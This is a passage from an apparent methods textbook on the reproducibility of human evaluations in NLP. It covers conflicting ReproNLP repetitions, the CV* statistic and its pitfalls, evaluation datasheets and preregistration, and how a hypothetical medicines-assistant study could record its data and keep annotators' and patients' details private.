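Even good documentation may not be enough to let others repeat a study. Plátek, Lango and Dušek (2023), in *With a Little Help from the Authors*, repeated a study whose authors had shared their data, code and instructions. The original study tested a program that highlights phrases a machine translation has left out or added. Two annotators judged whether the highlighted phrases were real errors.

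The annotation software no longer ran, because its developers had updated it and some programs it relied on had disappeared. The original authors had kept a Docker image, a packaged copy that includes everything the software needs to run. Plátek and colleagues also found a bug in the analysis script. When a sentence had several highlighted phrases, the script kept only the last judgement. This affected less than 4% of the data and hardly changed the results.

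The new annotators caused a much larger change. In the original study, 36.3% of the phrases highlighted as omissions were real omissions, but in the repetition only 14.2% were. Most of the gap came from trivial omissions, where a reader could easily infer what was missing. The original annotators counted 107 of these as errors, and the new ones counted 7. Both pairs had the same two pages of guidelines, with examples, but they differed on how minor an omission could be and still count as an error. The medicines team could have the same problem with missing warnings, so its instructions need examples of borderline cases as well as obvious ones.

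### Two repetitions, opposite results

In ReproNLP, a series of shared tasks, separate teams repeat the same published evaluations under common rules. One evaluation compared explanations of why a political claim was true or false. For each claim, a fact-checker had written one explanation, and two versions of a language model had produced the others. One version was trained only to explain, and the other to explain and judge the claim at the same time.

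In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated the part of the study on coverage, which is how fully an explanation includes the important points. Three PhD students with experience of fact-checking research ranked the three explanations for each of 40 claims, with 1 as the best. They used a spreadsheet like the original, with the explanations in the same shuffled order.

A second team did the same with its own annotators. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) compares the three sets of results, where lower values are better.

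| Source of the explanation | Original | Loakman and Lin | Second team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker | 1.46 | 1.58 | 2.18 |
| Model trained to explain and judge | 1.71 | 1.83 | 1.63 |
| Model trained only to explain | 1.88 | 2.03 | 1.93 |

Loakman and Lin reproduced the original study's ranking, although one of their three annotators preferred the better model to the fact-checker. The second team's annotators ranked the fact-checker last. If only one team had repeated the study, readers would have concluded either that it was highly repeatable or that its main result was wrong, depending on which team it was.

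Nobody could recalculate the published scores exactly, because the script that produced them was missing. The paper reported an average of 1.48 for the fact-checker, while Loakman and Lin got 1.47 from the original ratings for their 40 claims and Huidrom and Belz got 1.46. These differences don't matter here, but they could have changed the result of a closer comparison.

Huidrom and Belz had three groups of language models do the ranking to see which repetition was more believable. All three groups ranked the fact-checker first, so Huidrom and Belz concluded that the second team's result was probably the wrong one. That may be true, but in one group the fact-checker led by only 1.83 to 1.84. Language models may also share preferences that people don't have, so their agreement is weak evidence of what another group of people would choose.

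The same thing happened with two other evaluations from ReproNLP:

| Original study | One repetition | The other repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of meetings | Confirmed nearly all the findings | Confirmed about half, with almost no correlation between the scores |
| Summaries of basketball games | Confirmed all the findings | Confirmed a third, and put the original's worst system first |

These three cases show that a full record can't guarantee a stable result. The organisers had matched the details of the experiments closely, but the fact-checking and basketball studies used only three annotators each and the meeting study used four, few enough for one person to change the outcome. Huidrom and Belz chose the cases because the repetitions gave conflicting results, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

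### Matching scores and matching rankings

ReproNLP's teams often compare an original score with its repetition using the coefficient of variation, which expresses the spread of the scores as a percentage of their average. Belz's version includes a correction for small samples:

CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × (s* ÷ mean) × 100

Here n is the number of scores, and s* is their standard deviation, corrected for the small sample. If there are only two scores, the corrections almost cancel out, which leaves a simple rule:

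CV* ≈ (difference between the scores ÷ their mean) × 100

If A scores 4.0 in the original study and 3.6 in the repetition, the difference is 0.4 and the mean is 3.8, so CV* is about 10.5%. A CV* of zero means the scores are identical.

CV* depends on where the scale starts. If the team had labelled its scale 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same ratings would have averaged 3.0 and 2.6, and CV* would have been 14.3%. Loakman and Lin report values from 6.5% to 8.5% for their three explanations, using ranks that start at 1. Starting the ranks at 0 would raise these values to between 14.5% and 19.8%. Researchers should therefore start every scale at zero before comparing CV* across studies.

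CV* is also easy to miscalculate. Plátek and colleagues report a CV* of 19.56 for the share of highlighted omissions that were real, which fell from 36.3% to 14.2%. The correct value is about 87. They printed the corrected standard deviation without dividing it by the mean. They made the same mistake with another score, reporting 15.34 instead of about 56, so both results look far more repeatable than they were.

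A low CV* doesn't mean that a repetition supports the original conclusion. Suppose the hospital and a university both repeat the medicines study:

| | A's score | B's score | CV* for A and B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 3.8 | | A |
| Hospital | 3.6 | 3.4 | 10.5% and 11.1% | A |
| University | 3.8 | 3.9 | 5.1% and 2.6% | B |

The university's scores are closer to the original scores, but a different assistant came first. The hospital's annotators were stricter with both assistants, which lowered the scores without changing A's lead.

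The kind of match that matters depends on the claim. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes a distinction between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. In the medicines study, the value might be A's score of 4.0, the finding might be that A scored higher than B, and the conclusion might be that A gives patients more accurate advice. Someone choosing between the assistants needs the finding to be reproduced. A regulator that requires an average of at least 3.8 also needs the value to be reproduced, and A's score in the hospital's repetition would fall below that minimum.

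A repeat study can also produce the same rankings as the original even when the differences between scores have changed a lot. Plátek and colleagues confirmed the original study's main findings, including that the program was better at detecting omissions than additions. But the gap between the two fell from 34 percentage points to 12, which might matter to someone deciding whether to use the program.

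*A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) found that teams in one shared task mostly gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether results had been reproduced, but differed in how close the results had to be for a yes. The hospital should set its standard before collecting any ratings. For example, it could count the repetition as successful if A still leads and the new lead falls within the range expected from chance.

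### Datasheets, checklists and preregistration

Several tools help researchers record enough detail. The most detailed is the Human Evaluation Datasheet, whose first version came up earlier in connection with factual accuracy. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) describes the latest version, an online form with about 60 questions for a study of one quality and around 20 more for each extra quality. It covers the systems, outputs, annotators, definition of each quality, and ethics.

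The new version splits up some questions that people tended to answer only partly. It replaces the single question about the kind of annotators with four: whether they were experts, whether they were paid, whether the researchers knew them, and whether any were researchers on the study. It also has separate questions about agreement between annotators and each annotator's consistency over time.

The 20-item checklist from Mei and colleagues is much shorter. A team can go through it in a few minutes before submitting a paper, but a tick beside "guidelines" doesn't mean that the guidelines were complete.

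Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. It helps readers see whether a team chose its analysis after seeing the results, which a datasheet or checklist filled in afterwards can't show. Suppose A's lead isn't quite significant, and the medicines team notices that it becomes significant without annotator 12, who rated unusually fast. Excluding that person might be reasonable, but the team might never have checked anyone's speed if A had already been clearly ahead. If the plan had set a minimum time per output, the team would already have a rule for whether to exclude annotator 12. The team could still change the rule later, but readers would see that it had.

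Researchers can combine the datasheet with preregistration. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) notes that most of the datasheet's questions can be answered before a study begins, and selects 20 of them for planning a human evaluation. Belz and Thomson recommend completing the datasheet once the design is final, attaching it to the preregistration, and changing it afterwards only if something unforeseen happens, such as an annotator dropping out.

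The main objection is the work involved. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (Shimorina and Belz, 2022) reports that users of the first version found most of the questions straightforward, but that the whole form took considerable effort. Shimorina and Belz acknowledge that researchers have little incentive to fill it in, because doing so mainly helps later researchers. Belz and Thomson say the form becomes much quicker to fill in with practice and that its benefits far outweigh the effort, but they don't measure either.

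There is some evidence that datasheets are useful. In a 2021 shared task, the original researchers and the teams repeating their studies all filled in the form. This made it easy for the organisers to find differences that might explain the results, and it let the teams check that they were running the same study. But no experiment has compared similar studies with and without datasheets, so we don't know how much they improve repeatability. Mei and colleagues point out that authors complete such forms themselves and reviewers rarely check them.

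The medicines team would benefit from spending a few hours on the datasheet, because it would have to decide on details such as exclusions before they could affect the result. However, the datasheet's questions about the systems cover only their inputs, outputs, tasks and languages, so the team would have to record the model versions, sampling settings and reference answers separately.

### The medicines team's record

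The team should save these files as it goes along, because reconstructing them a year later may be impossible.

| What to record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| The annotator's screen | Screenshots of every page, the full instructions and training examples, and a packaged copy of the software that still runs |
| Reference answers | Every version, with its author, source and date, and a note of which annotators saw which version |
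| Lookup rules and evidence | The packets, approved websites and time limit, plus the passages and search terms that annotators saved |
| The assistants | The exact model version, date of each request, temperature, seed, hidden instructions if known, and whether web search was on |
| Outputs | The complete text of every output, including those that nobody rated |
| Ratings | Every individual rating, including hidden repeats and second ratings, before any averaging |
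| Exclusions | Each excluded annotator or rating, the reason, and whether the team made the decision before or after seeing the results |
| Analysis | The code that turns the ratings into the published figures, and the versions of the software it uses |

Saving the outputs is particularly important when a company can change or withdraw the assistant. *What Limits Us?* (2026), a survey of limitations that researchers admit in their own papers, quotes a team that warned of this problem with GPT-4. If the provider retires A's model, nobody can generate its answers again, but new annotators can still rate the saved ones.

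Each row in the ratings file should describe one rating. For example:

| Annotator | Prompt | Assistant | Seed | Reference version | Order shown | Rating | Type | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07 | 31 | B | 4 | 2 | 5th | 3 | First rating | No |

Someone could use rows like this to check whether annotator 07 was stricter than the others, whether ratings fell towards the end of a session, or whether a corrected reference answer changed the winner. They couldn't check any of this from a table of average scores. Individual ratings might also have helped explain the contradictory results for the fact-checking explanations, for example by showing whether an annotator had misread 1 as the worst rank.

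Before publishing the files, the team should give them to a colleague who didn't work on the study. On a different computer, the colleague tries to recalculate A's lead, then sets up the screen and rates one output. If the colleague has to ask the team for help with either task, the files are missing something.

When publishing the study's records, the team must keep annotators' names, email addresses, payment details and platform account numbers private, and identify each person by a random code. It should keep the list linking codes to names in a separate, secure file and delete that file when nobody needs it any more. With only 20 annotators, a few personal details can identify someone, because there may be only one male pharmacist over 60. The team should therefore publish broad summaries of age, sex and occupation instead of attaching each annotator's details to their ratings.

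Patients' questions need even more care. "I'm 34, I have lupus and I'm eight weeks pregnant, can I take this?" may identify its writer to people who know her, even without a name. If the patients didn't agree to publication, the team can't release their questions, and may have to keep the assistants' outputs private too because they often repeat details from the question. The team could avoid this problem by having a pharmacist invent questions based on common ones, but it would have to do so before generating any outputs.

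Consent forms should state exactly what the team plans to share. If annotators agreed only to let the team use their ratings, the team can't publish those ratings later just because a journal asks. Comments need checking for personal details, since an annotator might write "my mother had this reaction". Saved web pages may be under copyright, in which case the team can publish the address, date and a short passage instead of the whole page.

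If the team withholds anything, it should state what and why, and whether other researchers can apply to see it. Applications should go to a university archive or a similar institution instead of a team member's email address, which may stop working when that person changes jobs.
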